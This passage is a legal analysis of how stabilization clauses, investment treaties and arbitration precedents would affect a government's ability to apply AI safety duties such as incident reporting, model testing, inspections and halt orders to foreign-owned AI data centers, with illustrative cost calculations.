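Peru gives investors a protection that English law does not. Article 62 of its 1993 constitution lets the state grant guarantees through a "law-contract" that legislation cannot modify. Peru's legal-stability agreements use this power, typically to hold income tax, access to foreign currency and certain other rules constant for ten years. If Congress raised income tax in the fifth year, a company with such an agreement could keep paying the old rate. Congress could remove the protection only by amending the constitution, which requires either a referendum or a two-thirds vote in two successive legislative sessions.

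The protection is strong but limited to what the agreement covers. An agreement that holds income tax constant does not protect the company from a duty to report AI incidents. The outcome would be less certain if a Peruvian government signed a law-contract covering all regulation. For ordinary contracts, Peru's Constitutional Tribunal has read article 62 alongside another provision, which protects agreements only if they respect laws of public order. A government could argue that AI safety rules are such laws, but it is uncertain whether this would succeed against a law-contract.

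Colombia tried a similar instrument with a weaker guarantee. Law 963 of 2005 let investors sign legal-stability contracts for three to twenty years. Each contract listed the rules the investment depended on, and the investor paid a yearly premium, normally 1% of the investment's value. In 2006 the Constitutional Court upheld the law in judgment C-320, on the understanding that the state's lawmaking bodies kept all their powers, including the power to change the listed rules. Investors could go to court over the consequences of such a change. Congress repealed the law in 2012 but left existing contracts in place.

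The Colombian ruling comes close to *Winstar*, although it started from a statute that appeared to freeze the law. It shows that a country can charge investors a fee for legal stability without accepting that the promise binds its legislature. Argentina's guarantee has had no comparable test. It rests on a statute, which a later Congress can repeal. But Argentina's constitution protects property and ranks treaties above statutes, and the regime declares its benefits to be investments under those treaties. Wong and Ali describe commentary on such statutory promises as scant, so an investor relying on one has less precedent than the holder of a contract.

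### Promises from a province or a ministry

A province's promise does not bind the national legislature, but it can still be expensive. If Alberta promised to pay a data center's costs of complying with federal law, it would be liable for the cost of federal decisions it could not prevent. If it then broke the promise, a foreign investor with treaty rights could bring a claim against Canada, as Windstream did over Ontario's wind policy.

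Towns may lack the power to promise either stable rules or compensation for changing them. In *Pacific National Investments v. Victoria* (2000), a developer argued that Victoria, British Columbia, had implicitly agreed to keep a waterfront site's zoning or pay if it changed. A majority of Canada's Supreme Court held that the city had no legal authority to make either promise. California's development agreements avoid this problem because the state legislature has authorized them.

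A state's own law usually determines whether a ministry had the authority to sign an agreement, but foreign tribunals can favor the party relying on the signature. Aminoil's 1973 agreement with Kuwait needed parliament's ratification but never received it. The tribunal still held the agreement binding as an interim arrangement, because the minister of finance and oil had countersigned the company's letter accepting it. The arbitrators added that a tribunal should presume an economics minister's capacity to make such agreements, as it would a foreign minister's in dealings between states. Neither side disputed the minister's authority, and the agreement had raised the company's payments to the state, so the presumption was not tested against a government trying to escape the agreement. Even so, a finance or justice ministry that learns of a data-center deal after another ministry has signed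 it cannot safely assume that the deal is void.

### Why EU members cannot contract out of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates companies that develop or use AI systems, is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without a national statute. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law takes priority over conflicting national law. If Poland signed a contract exempting a data-center company from the AI Act, Polish courts would have to disregard the exemption, and the European Commission could take Poland to court for granting it. Poland also could not guarantee that the Act would stay the same, because the EU institutions decide on amendments.

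If a government promises compensation instead, payments that relieve one company of a cost its competitors bear are likely to count as state aid, which generally needs the Commission's approval. Romania, for example, offered investors in poor regions tax and customs benefits for a fixed period, then withdrew most of them early to meet EU rules before joining. In *Micula v. Romania* (2013), an ICSID tribunal ordered it to compensate Swedish investors. Two years later, the Commission decided that paying the award would itself be illegal state aid.

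EU courts have also ruled out arbitration between member states and investors from other member states. An American company may still be able to arbitrate, since Poland, Romania and several other members have investment treaties with the United States. A tribunal outside the EU could award damages for the loss of an exemption that no court inside the EU would enforce. Member states can still make stability promises about matters that EU law leaves to them, such as some property taxes and much of planning. A tax promise to a single company may need approval as state aid, however.

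### The same clause in Britain and in Peru

Suppose a British minister signed a thirty-year clause freezing all law for a data center, and Parliament then passed both the inspectorate levy and the testing duty. The company would have to comply with both, because no British court would set aside an act of Parliament to honor a minister's contract. Under an economic-equilibrium clause, the company would still have to comply but could probably sue for the promised payment. Parliament could cancel the debt in clear words, as Western Australia's did, though this would do some harm to the country's reputation with investors.

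An American company would then have fewer options than the arbitrations against Libya and Kuwait suggest. The United States has no investment treaty with Britain, and its trade agreements with Canada and Australia do not give new American investors a general right to arbitrate against those governments. Unless the company had invested through a country with a suitable treaty, it would need an arbitration clause in its contract. A British or Canadian government that refused to include one would keep disputes over AI safety rules in its own courts, and its parliament would have final authority over them.

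In Peru, a law-contract that covered only taxes would exempt the data center from the levy but not from the testing duty. One that covered all regulation might exempt it from both, and Congress could not correct the mistake with an ordinary law. The government would have to persuade the company to amend the contract, win the public-order argument in court, or wait for the contract to expire.

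## What breaking the promise costs

A state that breaks a stability promise usually has to pay the investor, but it can keep the new law. Dupuy's order that Libya perform its oil concessions was an exception. Some treaties now expressly limit the remedy. Under the US–Peru trade agreement, a tribunal may award only money or the return of property, and the state may pay instead of returning the property. Foreign courts also have to enforce only the sums of money in an ICSID award. If a regulator closes a data center, an award may compensate the owner years later, but it will not reopen the data center. Quinn Emanuel therefore tells lenders not to treat a treaty claim as a substitute for protections in their own contracts.

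### How tribunals calculate the loss

The usual standard for compensation comes from a 1928 judgment about a German-owned factory at Chorzów that Poland had seized. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that compensation should, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of the illegal act. Tribunals therefore compare the project's actual value with its value if the state had kept its promise.

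Suppose a state collects the $10 million inspectorate levy for five years without compensating the data center, despite a full economic-equilibrium clause. A tribunal would add interest to the five payments already made, bringing them to about $55 million at 5% a year. It would discount the 15 payments still to come, which are worth about $76 million at 10% a year. The state would owe about $131 million, compared with the $85 million that would have compensated the company in full at the start. By then the state would have collected $50 million from the levy, and it could keep collecting it. If it exempted the data center after losing the case, it would owe only the $55 million.

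Companies find it harder to prove lost profits on something they have not built. After protests, Peru revoked the decree that allowed the Canadian company Bear Creek to develop a silver mine at Santa Ana, and in 2017 an ICSID tribunal held that this was an indirect expropriation. Bear Creek had claimed about $522 million, largely for future profits. The mine had never operated and had poor prospects of winning local acceptance, so the tribunal awarded about $18 million, roughly what the company had spent. The owner of a data center with signed leases could prove future income much more easily, at least for the term of the leases. For a planned but unbuilt second phase, the owner might recover little more than what it spent on land and design.

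### From a contract to an international claim

An investor can most simply bring a claim under an arbitration clause in the agreement itself, because it then needs no treaty. In *Duke Energy v. Peru* (2008), a Bermuda subsidiary of the American power company Duke relied on a legal-stability agreement it had signed with Peru in 2001. Peru's tax authority had audited a Peruvian electricity generator in which Duke had invested and challenged tax benefits that the generator claimed from an earlier merger, though Peru had not raised a tax rate.

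The *Duke* tribunal held that a guarantee of a stable tax regime protects an investor from new tax laws, from detrimental changes to a settled interpretation of existing laws, and from patently unreasonable applications of those laws. A majority found that the tax authority's treatment of the merger broke the guarantee and awarded about $18.4 million plus interest. A separate claim about depreciation failed. To use this reasoning against an AI regulator, an investor would have to show that the regulator had already settled on a different interpretation, which may be difficult when most of the rules are new.

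If the contract has no suitable arbitration clause, an investor may be able to rely on an umbrella clause in a treaty. Tribunals disagree about whether these clauses turn a breach of contract into a breach of the treaty. In *SGS v. Pakistan* (2003), which concerned a customs-inspection contract, the tribunal held that the clause did not. In *SGS v. Philippines* (2004), which concerned a similar contract with the same Swiss company, another tribunal held that an umbrella clause could, but left the company to establish in the Philippine courts how much it was owed.

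An investor's claim may also fail because the investor did not sign the contract. The American oil company Burlington had invested in two Ecuadorian oil fields through a subsidiary. The subsidiary's contracts contained an economic-equilibrium clause, under which the parties' shares of production would be adjusted to offset tax changes. In 2006 a new law gave the state at least half of the revenue above a reference price for oil, and in 2007 the government raised its share to 99%.

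In *Burlington v. Ecuador*, the tribunal held in 2012 that Ecuador should have corrected the shares, but a majority rejected the umbrella-clause claim because Burlington was not a party to the contracts. The tribunal also found that even the 99% rate was not an expropriation, since Burlington had not proved that it destroyed the value of the investment. Burlington won because Ecuador later took over the oil fields. In 2017 the tribunal awarded Burlington about $380 million for that loss and Ecuador about $42 million on counterclaims, mostly for environmental damage.

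A hyperscaler could face the same obstacle if only its project company holds the stability promise. Under some treaties, a shareholder can avoid it by claiming on behalf of a local company it controls.

### What a specific promise adds to a treaty

If a treaty has no umbrella clause, the investor can still argue that the state created a legitimate expectation, which the fair-treatment standard protects. A treaty alone rarely creates an expectation that the law will stay the same. In *Parkerings v. Lithuania* (2007), a Norwegian company had agreed with the city of Vilnius to build and run car parks. Lithuania then changed its laws on local government and parking, which made some of the agreed terms unlawful, and the city ended the contract. The tribunal rejected all of the company's claims.

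The *Parkerings* tribunal held that a state may change its laws unless it has agreed not to, in a stabilization clause or some other form. The company had invested in a country that was replacing Soviet institutions and preparing to join the European Union, so it should have expected the law to change. It could have asked for a stabilization clause but did not. An AI company that builds a data center in 2026 without such a clause is in a similar position, because most governments have said they are still deciding how to regulate AI.

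Quinn Emanuel finds much the same distinction in the cases over Spain's cuts to payments for renewable energy. Spain won some cases in which investors had relied only on a general scheme. One was *Charanne* (2016), which concerned the first, smaller cuts. Investors who could point to more individualized assurances recovered large sums, including €101 million in *Infrastructure Services Luxembourg* (2018) and €300 million in *E.ON* (2024). As of June 2026, Spain was still seeking to annul the *E.ON* award.

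Not all the awards fit this pattern. In *Eiser v. Spain* (2017), the tribunal awarded €128 million without finding an individual promise, because Spain had replaced the whole system on which the investors relied. An annulment committee canceled the award in 2020 over an arbitrator's undisclosed links to the investors' damages expert, without settling whether investors need an individual promise to win. Italy had signed twenty-year contracts with individual solar plants through its grid operator, then cut their payments by 17 to 25%. At least six tribunals have decided claims about those cuts, some for Italy and some for the investors. A signed promise therefore improves an investor's chances but does not guarantee a win.

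In *Micula v. Romania*, Romania offered benefits to investors in poor regions through a general ordinance, but it also certified each investor that qualified. It withdrew most of the benefits in 2005, before joining the EU. A majority of the tribunal held that the ordinance and certificates together had created a legitimate expectation that the benefits would last until 2009. It accepted that preparing for EU membership was a reasonable aim, but found that Romania had warned the investors too late and had kept them bound by their own obligations, including a duty to stay in the region. The tribunal awarded 376 million lei, then about $116 million, plus interest.

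*Micula* is relevant to regimes like Argentina's, in which each approved company also receives an individual decision under a general law. It also shows that a state may have to pay even when it has a sound public reason for changing the rules. Romania might have reduced its liability by giving notice, allowing a transition period and relieving investors of their own obligations. A government introducing an AI safety duty could take the same steps at little cost.

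### Freeport and the second phase of a mine

The closest precedent for a dispute about a data center's expansion comes from a Peruvian copper mine. Freeport-McMoRan, an American mining company, indirectly owns 53.56% of Sociedad Minera Cerro Verde, which operates the mine. In 1998 Cerro Verde signed a fifteen-year stability agreement with Peru. Cerro Verde was about to spend $237 million to increase the mine's output by leaching, which uses acid to dissolve copper from heaps of crushed ore. The agreement described this plan by citing a 1996 feasibility study.

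In 2004 Peru adopted a royalty on mining, and Cerro Verde decided to invest $850 million in a concentrator. The plant turned a different ore from the same concessions into a different product, copper concentrate. The tax authority later charged royalties on the ore it processed between October 2006 and 2013, and applied the ordinary tax rules to the plant. Freeport claimed at least $942.2 million plus interest under the US–Peru trade agreement.

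#### What the agreement protected

The outcome depended on whether Peru had promised stability for the whole mine or only for the leaching project. Both sides agreed that Peruvian law governed this question. Freeport argued in ICSID's *Freeport-McMoran Inc. v. Republic of Peru* (2024) that the mining law extended a stability agreement to every investment within the concession or mining unit. A majority of the tribunal disagreed. The law required an applicant to submit a detailed study of its project's works, cost, schedule and expected output. The majority reasoned that Peru would not have asked for such detail about one project if the guarantee automatically covered any other project on the site.

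The agreement's wording supported the same conclusion. It referred throughout to the "leaching project" and never mentioned a concentrator. The majority read its list of Cerro Verde's concessions as a description of the project's location. The company could change its investment plan only if the plan's final object stayed the same. Cerro Verde's former president, testifying for Freeport, called the reference to leaching alone "the elephant in the room" for Phelps Dodge, then the mine's parent company.

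Peru's Supreme Court had considered the agreement in a case about 2008 royalties. The arbitrators did not treat that decision as binding and interpreted the agreement for themselves. A host government therefore cannot rely on a favorable ruling from its own courts to settle what a stabilization clause means in arbitration.

#### The assurance nobody wrote down

Freeport also relied on María Chappuis, Peru's former director general of mining, who testified that while in office she had told the company the agreement would cover the concentrator if it extended an existing processing concession to include the plant. The company obtained the extension in October 2004. But nobody produced a note, minutes or an email recording her assurance. The company's legal director said that its emails had been erased in 2014, an explanation the majority found unconvincing for an investment of this size. When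 asked whether officials had explicitly confirmed that the extension would shield the plant from the royalty, Cerro Verde's former president answered that "it was implied."

The majority found the assurance unproven and added that it would not have been enough anyway. Chappuis had no authority to amend a stability agreement, and the company knew that her vice-minister disagreed with her. In 2003 the company had written to the ministry that the agreement mentioned only the leaching project, and in 2004 it had asked for an addendum to include the concentrator. The majority concluded that a company with such doubts about an investment of more than $800 million should have obtained a written answer.

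This part of the award helps a government whose officials made enthusiastic remarks while courting a data-center developer. It also gives governments a reason to answer in writing when a company asks what its agreement covers. Peru benefited from a September 2003 ministry report stating that the stable regime applied to the leaching project and not to the company.

#### Two tax regimes on one site

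Freeport had a second claim, about the leaching operation that the agreement did protect. Both sides agreed that Peru had applied some ordinary taxes and depreciation rules to it. The majority still rejected the claim, because Cerro Verde had not kept separate accounts for the protected and unprotected parts of the mine or given the tax authority documents that would have distinguished them. Freeport objected that Peruvian law did not explain how to divide shared costs. The majority answered that accountants had several methods and that the company could have asked the authority which one to use.

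The same problem would arise on a data-center campus where an old hall and a new one share a substation, cooling equipment and staff. An owner whose promise covers the first hall would need to separate that hall's costs from the start. This would be easier for a government to handle if the agreement specified how to separate the costs and required meters and accounts for each phase.

#### The dissent and the annulment proceedings

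Guido Santiago Tawil, who had also sat in *Duke*, dissented. In his view the agreement protected the whole mining unit, so the stable regime covered all new investments within it. He thought the feasibility study only proved that the company had met the minimum investment, and that "leaching project" was just a label. He noted that Peru had amended its mining law and regulations in 2014 and 2019 to define the scope of these agreements, and inferred that the earlier rules were at least ambiguous. He would also have found a breach of the trade agreement's fair-treatment standard, partly because Peru refused to waive penalties and interest.

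The majority had the better argument on what the agreement covered. The company's request for an addendum is hard to explain if it believed the agreement already protected the concentrator. The official reasons for the 2014 amendment also stated that existing law did not allow protection for investments outside the feasibility study. Tawil is more persuasive on the penalties, since a company can be wrong about a contract and still have had reasonable doubts about it.

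italaw's *Freeport-McMoRan Inc. v. Republic of Peru* records that each side had to bear its own costs and half the costs of the arbitration. The dispute continues. In September 2024 Freeport asked ICSID to annul part of the award. Freeport-McMoRan's *Application for Partial Annulment* accuses the majority of leaving claims worth $417 million undecided by confusing them with other claims that it had dismissed on jurisdiction. Republic of Peru (2026), its reply to that argument, calls the application "an appeal in disguise." The objection matters because an annulment committee cannot correct a mistaken reading of a contract. It can annul an award only for a few serious faults, such as a manifest excess of powers or a failure to give reasons.

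In March 2026 Peru instead asked for a ruling on what the award means, in its *Request for Interpretation*. The annulment committee then suspended its work and canceled a hearing planned for May, according to ICSID's *Freeport-McMoRan Inc v Republic of Peru* (2026). The two sides were still exchanging arguments in July, when Freeport-McMoRan (2026) answered Peru's latest submission. A Dutch company with a 21% stake in the mine also brought a parallel claim against Peru, listed in UNCTAD's *SMM Cerro v. Peru*. One disputed contract can thus lead to several arbitrations by different shareholders, and the tribunals may reach different conclusions.

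#### A data center's second hall

Suppose a company signs a stability agreement for a 100-megawatt data center that provides ordinary cloud services. Six years later, after the host has introduced a testing duty, the company builds a 500-megawatt AI training hall on the adjoining land. If the agreement describes the first building and its planned capacity, it would not cover the new hall under the *Freeport* majority's approach, and the host could apply the testing duty there without owing compensation.

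Replacing worn-out chips in the first hall is a harder case. The company could argue that it was renewing the same project, as its agreement had anticipated. The host could argue that a hall refitted to train AI models had become a different project, just as a concentrator differed from a leaching plant. The answer would depend on whether the agreement defined the project by address, power capacity or type of computing, or as "the campus and any expansion." The last definition would deny the host most of the protection that Peru got from its agreement's narrow wording. Because *Freeport* rested on Peruvian law, a tribunal hearing a case against another host would also have to examine that host's statutes.

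### Regulating for public welfare

A state can defend itself by showing that it made a general, non-discriminatory rule in good faith to protect the public. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tobacco company challenged rules that required health warnings on 80% of the front and back of cigarette packs and allowed only one variant of each brand. The tribunal found both measures a valid exercise of Uruguay's power to protect public health, rejected all the claims, and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's costs. One arbitrator dissented in part because he considered the one-variant rule arbitrary.

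If an AI testing law applied equally to domestic and foreign companies, the state would have a strong defense against a claim based on a treaty alone, but a much weaker one against a claim based on an express promise. The *Philip Morris* tribunal said that states may change general legislation, "at least in the absence of a stabilization clause." *Methanex v. United States* (2005), which upheld California's ban on a gasoline additive, made a similar exception for specific commitments to an investor.

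This distinction is sound, because a good reason for a law is not a defense to a claim for payment under an economic-equilibrium clause. Public purpose may still affect how a tribunal interprets vague wording. The *Aminoil* majority refused to infer a promise not to nationalize from general language, and a tribunal might be just as reluctant to infer that a government had promised to shield a company from safety laws.

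The state also has to act on the reasons it gives. The *Windstream* tribunal found that Ontario did relatively little to resolve the scientific uncertainty it had cited, and left the developer in legal limbo. A host that suspended large AI training runs while it studied their risks would be in a better position if it funded the study, set a review date and told the company what would happen to its contract.

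Some governments settle before a tribunal rules. After Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear plants sooner, the Swedish company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion at ICSID, and Germany agreed in 2021 to pay it €1.425 billion. Quinn Emanuel treats this as evidence that the threat of arbitration can produce compensation, but Germany's Constitutional Court had also found the compensation rules inadequate, so the payment cannot be attributed to arbitration alone.

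### Security and necessity

Many modern treaties contain an exception for essential security interests. Some let the state judge what its security requires, while others let a tribunal review the decision. The result can depend on the exact wording, as it did after India canceled a satellite deal in 2011. Antrix, a state-owned company, had agreed to lease capacity on two satellites to an Indian company, Devas. The government said it needed the radio spectrum for the military and other public uses.

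Devas's Mauritian shareholders and its German shareholder, Deutsche Telekom, brought claims under different treaties. In the Mauritian case, a majority of the tribunal accepted India's security defense for 60% of the spectrum, and the tribunal later awarded about $111 million for the rest. Unlike the Mauritian treaty, the German one protected only measures that were necessary for security. The tribunal in the German case rejected the defense because India had not shown that the cancellation was necessary, and awarded about $93 million plus interest.

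Devas itself arbitrated under its contract, where neither treaty's exception applied, and won $562.5 million from Antrix. An Indian court set that award aside in 2022, citing fraud by Devas. Even so, the case illustrates why a treaty exception may not protect a host government from a claim under its own contract. The contract, or the law that governs it, needs a security exception too. A government that cut off a data center after a theft of AI models, for example, could win under the treaty and still owe compensation under its host-government agreement.

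Necessity is a separate defense under customary international law. The state must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and that it did not contribute substantially to the situation. Argentina invoked necessity to defend freezing gas tariffs after its economic collapse in 2001. The gas licenses had linked those tariffs to the US dollar and contained an intangibility clause covering their basic rules.

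The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) rejected Argentina's necessity defense and awarded CMS, an American company, $133.2 million. In *LG&E v. Argentina*, which concerned the same crisis and similar licenses, another tribunal excused Argentina for about 17 months and held it liable for losses outside that period. An annulment committee later found serious errors in how the *CMS* tribunal had handled necessity, but it lacked the power to overturn the award on that ground.

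The necessity defense fits emergency orders better than permanent rules. If an AI system in a data center were attacking hospitals, an order to switch it off could meet the test, and an express stability promise would not necessarily rule out the defense. A permanent duty to test every new model would rarely qualify, because it addresses a continuing risk and the state could usually adopt it while paying the promised compensation. The defense lasts only as long as the danger does, and the state may still have to compensate the investor for losses during that time.

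### Collecting an award

States pay or settle most awards. ICSID examined its own awards up to the end of 2021 and found that, where it knew the outcome, states had paid or settled about 90% of awards for damages. Investors who settled may have accepted less than the award. The Czech Republic paid $355 million in *CME*, one of the largest awards of its time. Unpaid awards accrue interest, and refusing to pay can damage a country's credit and its reputation with investors.

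If a state does not pay an award, the investor can ask courts in other countries to seize the state's assets. For awards outside the ICSID system, a court can refuse enforcement on limited grounds under the 1958 New York Convention, including a conflict with its own public policy. Under either system, an investor generally cannot take property that serves a government function, such as an embassy, and must find commercial assets. Quinn Emanuel describes how the investor Franz Sedelmayer pursued Russia through several countries' courts for years and recovered only part of his award.

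Rich countries may also refuse to pay, as Spain has. Its unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen within a year, with at least $1.3 billion outstanding by the count Quinn Emanuel cites. EU law gives Spain a reason to resist claims from investors in other member states, but courts in Australia, Britain and the United States have allowed enforcement. Britain's Supreme Court likewise let the investors in *Micula* enforce their award in 2020 while the EU courts were still considering the state-aid question. If an EU government grants an unlawful exemption, Brussels could therefore forbid it to pay an award that a court elsewhere orders it to pay.

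### Data-center claims so far

No investor-state claim over a broken stability promise to a data center had become public by September 2026, but law firms expect similar claims. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Dispute*, published that month, predicts that investors will sue governments that encourage a project and then withdraw its permits, or that cut tax or energy incentives. It uses Spain as its model for the incentive claims. Its data-center examples are a Dutch campus that developers abandoned after public opposition and a Chilean project that needed a major redesign after it lost part of its permits. It reports no treaty claim over either.

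Quinn Emanuel's nearest example in June was *Huawei v. Sweden*, which was still pending. Huawei filed the case in 2022 after Sweden excluded its equipment from 5G networks on security grounds. The case involves no promise to keep the law stable, so its outcome will be more relevant to security defenses than to stabilization clauses.

Both firms advise investors on these claims and had good reason to mention any data-center case they knew of and could discuss. A confidential contract claim could still exist without their knowledge. Most of the largest AI data-center deals date from 2025 or later, and a dispute over a change in law can take years to reach a tribunal. Peru's tax authority first assessed Cerro Verde for the concentrator's royalties in 2009, Freeport filed its claim in 2020, and the tribunal decided it in 2024.

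## Which AI safety duties a clause would catch

No tribunal is known to have applied a stabilization clause to an AI safety law, but governments have now adopted or proposed enough of these laws to compare them with the usual clauses. A clause helps against a new duty only if it protects the company that bears the duty, covers that field of law, and predates the duty. Under an economic-equilibrium clause, the cost of compliance then determines how much the state owes.

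Up to three companies may work at one site. The owner holds the land and the building, a cloud operator installs servers and sells computing, and a model developer trains and runs AI systems on those servers. According to the law firm BCLP's *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements* (2026), the landlord is usually responsible for the building and core infrastructure, and the tenant for its own servers and the AI models on them.

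In recent deals, different companies fill these roles. In September 2026 the Australian company Firmus agreed to supply OpenAI with computing from two data centers in Malaysia (The Straits Times, *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity*, 2026). OpenAI is a customer, so any promise Malaysia made to Firmus would not automatically protect OpenAI. Anthropic will be a tenant at a planned 2.16-gigawatt campus near Brisbane (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*, 2026). A hyperscaler that trains its own models in its own building fills all three roles. In other deals, the stability promise is usually made to the owner's project company, while most AI safety laws are aimed at the developer.

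### Six duties and who bears them

Of the six duties, incident reporting is the most advanced in law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Australia announced on November 10, 2026, that it would require rapid notification from "frontier AI" companies, meaning those with the most advanced models. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or a definition of a notifiable incident.

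All three measures put the duty on the developer, so a stabilization clause that protects only the landlord would not affect them. Site operators have separate reporting duties, such as those under the US law CIRCIA, which will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. A&O Shearman notes that operators cannot transfer such duties to their tenants. If a host government adopted a similar rule and the landlord ran the facility itself, the landlord's clause could apply.

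A duty to report large training runs can fall on either the developer or the cloud operator. The AI Act puts it on the developer, who must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model meets this threshold if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for this reporting.

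A host has good reason to place AI safety duties on the cloud operator, which keeps customer records and electricity meters in the country, while the AI developer may be abroad and hard to compel. But the operator is also more likely than the developer to own the project company or be covered by its stabilization clause. The party easiest for the host to regulate may therefore have the best claim to exemption or compensation.

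Pre-release testing rules apply to a product more than a place. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including through adversarial tests designed to provoke dangerous behavior. It covers any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. Britain has no comparable statute, and its AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. A House of Commons committee, which can only recommend legislation, wants mandatory, independently scrutinized safety assessments before companies deploy high-risk systems, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

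A full freezing clause for a data center is a weak defense against a duty to test models before selling them to the host's residents. That duty would apply equally to models trained abroad, so the developer would have to argue that a promise about the data center also covered sales of the models trained there. The developer would have a better argument if the host required tests before a model could leave the site where it was trained.

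Outside inspectors need access to models, and sometimes to buildings. The Commission can evaluate powerful models itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to source code. An Australian parliamentary committee went further in its final report, recommending that evaluators be embedded in AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). Companies that train models offshore could meet this requirement through the network of AI safety institutes in other countries. The Australian government has promised independent evaluation but has not yet adopted the committee's proposal.

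The developer can give evaluators access to its models and records, but only the owner or operator can let someone in to check chips and power use. A full stabilization clause would cover a new law requiring the owner to allow such inspections. BCLP reports that leases now routinely let tenants audit where their data is stored, so an owner would struggle to argue that every inspection disrupts the site. However, a regulator examining one tenant's models raises confidentiality problems that a tenant checking its own data does not.

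Security standards protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them has copied the model. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that rents space therefore has to rely on its lease to meet this duty in a building it does not own. BCLP describes leases with security schedules that specify biometric entry, crash barriers and constant surveillance.

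Other security rules apply directly to the site operator. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed banning data-center operators and other essential entities from using components from designated high-risk suppliers in key assets. Operators could have to phase out components already installed, and fines could reach 7% of worldwide turnover. If a host outside the EU adopted such a rule, an owner might have to replace working equipment years early, and a full economic-equilibrium clause would make the host pay for the replacement.

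Proposals for a power to halt computing come mainly from Britain. The Commons committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban deployment, and suspend services with uncontrollable risks. The European Commission can already order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that is different from halting the computing itself. None of the six obligations that Australia announced in November includes a power to halt computing.

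Who must carry out a halt order depends on its wording. An order to a developer to stop one training run leaves the building operating and other customers unaffected. An order to the owner to cut the power stops every customer's work, and it falls on the company most likely to hold a stabilization promise from the government. Súper RIGI's guarantee of uninterrupted operation would hinder either order if the order stopped the project's operations.

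### The duties under three clauses

The table compares the six duties under a freezing clause limited to tax, a freezing clause covering all law, and an economic-equilibrium clause covering all law. In each case, the clause is a promise to the company that bears the duty, predates the duty, and has no exceptions or cost thresholds.

| Duty | Usual bearer | Tax-only freezing clause | Full freezing clause | Full economic-equilibrium clause |
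|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Developer; site operator for cyber incidents | Applies, no compensation | Exempt for incidents at the project | Applies; state pays the added cost |
| Reporting large training runs | Developer or cloud operator | Applies, no compensation | Exempt for runs at the project | Applies; state pays the added cost |
| Pre-release testing | Developer | Applies, no compensation | Exempt for work at the site; rules on sale probably still apply | Applies; state pays for extra tests and perhaps for delay |
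| Access for inspectors | Developer; owner or operator for site visits | Applies, no compensation | Company can refuse inspections under new powers | Applies; state pays for staff time and lost computing |
| Security of model weights | Developer; owner or operator for the building | Applies, no compensation | Only the standards in force at signing apply | Applies; state pays for upgrades |
| Order to halt computing | Whoever receives the order | Applies, unless the deal also guarantees operation | New halt powers do not apply to the project | Applies; state pays for lost income |

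A tax-only clause leaves all six duties in place because none of them is a tax. Under a full freezing clause, "exempt" means that the contract promises an exemption, which a local court might not enforce.

If the host government makes the promise only to the data center's owner, as is common, the clause matters only for rules about the building, such as site visits, physical security and orders to cut the power.

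One law can contain duties of both kinds. Australia's national AI standards will also include mandatory energy and water requirements for large AI data centers, according to the *Office of AI* page of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The parliamentary committee has separately recommended licenses for AI infrastructure, with standards for power, water and location. An Australian data-center owner with a full freezing clause could resist these requirements, while its tenant would still have to comply with the safety duties in the same standards.

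The parties may also dispute which field of law a duty belongs to. A government might classify a duty to secure model weights as national security law, while the company classifies it as ordinary regulation of its business. The classification would not matter under a clause covering all law, but it could decide the case under one covering only "economic regulation." Under either classification, a public-welfare defense would probably help the state little against an express promise.

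### What the duties would cost at one large site

This example assumes a 500-megawatt data center with revenue of $6 billion a year, a 30-year stability promise and a discount rate of 10%. At that rate, $1 paid every year for 30 years is worth about $9.43 today. The costs in the table are also assumptions, chosen to show relative size, and none comes from a real site.

| Duty | Assumed cost | Present value |
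|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of reporting | $5 million a year | $47 million |
| Pre-release testing | 0.1% of revenue, or $6 million a year | $57 million |
| Security of model weights | $100 million at the start, then $10 million a year | $194 million |
| Access for inspectors | 1% of revenue, or $60 million a year | $566 million |
| Order to halt computing | One halt of 60 days, immediately | $986 million |

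The halt costs 60 days of revenue, which is more than the combined cost of thirty years of reporting, testing and inspections. Its cost in today's money depends on when it happens, and would be $380 million in year ten.

Lost revenue overstates the loss, because a site that stops computing also stops buying most of its electricity. If it normally drew all 500 megawatts, it would save 720,000 megawatt-hours over 60 days, or about $43 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. That still leaves a loss of $943 million. The company would still have to pay its lenders and staff, and its chips would lose value while idle. If the site had spare capacity afterward, it could make up some of the postponed work.

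A government may never need to halt the site. If the chance of a 60-day halt were 2% a year, the expected cost would be about $20 million a year, with a present value of $186 million, or about a third of the cost of the inspections. But a halt could leave the government owing nearly $1 billion within two months, while its finance ministry can spread the cost of inspections over thirty years.

The amount the state owes also depends on who holds the promise. The $6 billion is what a cloud operator earns from selling computing. Suppose the operator rents the building for $900 million a year. If the operator holds an economic-equilibrium promise, it could claim up to $986 million for the halt. If only the landlord holds one, the landlord could claim about $148 million when the lease suspends rent during the halt, and nothing when the tenant has to keep paying. The state's liability could therefore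 depend partly on a lease it did not sign.

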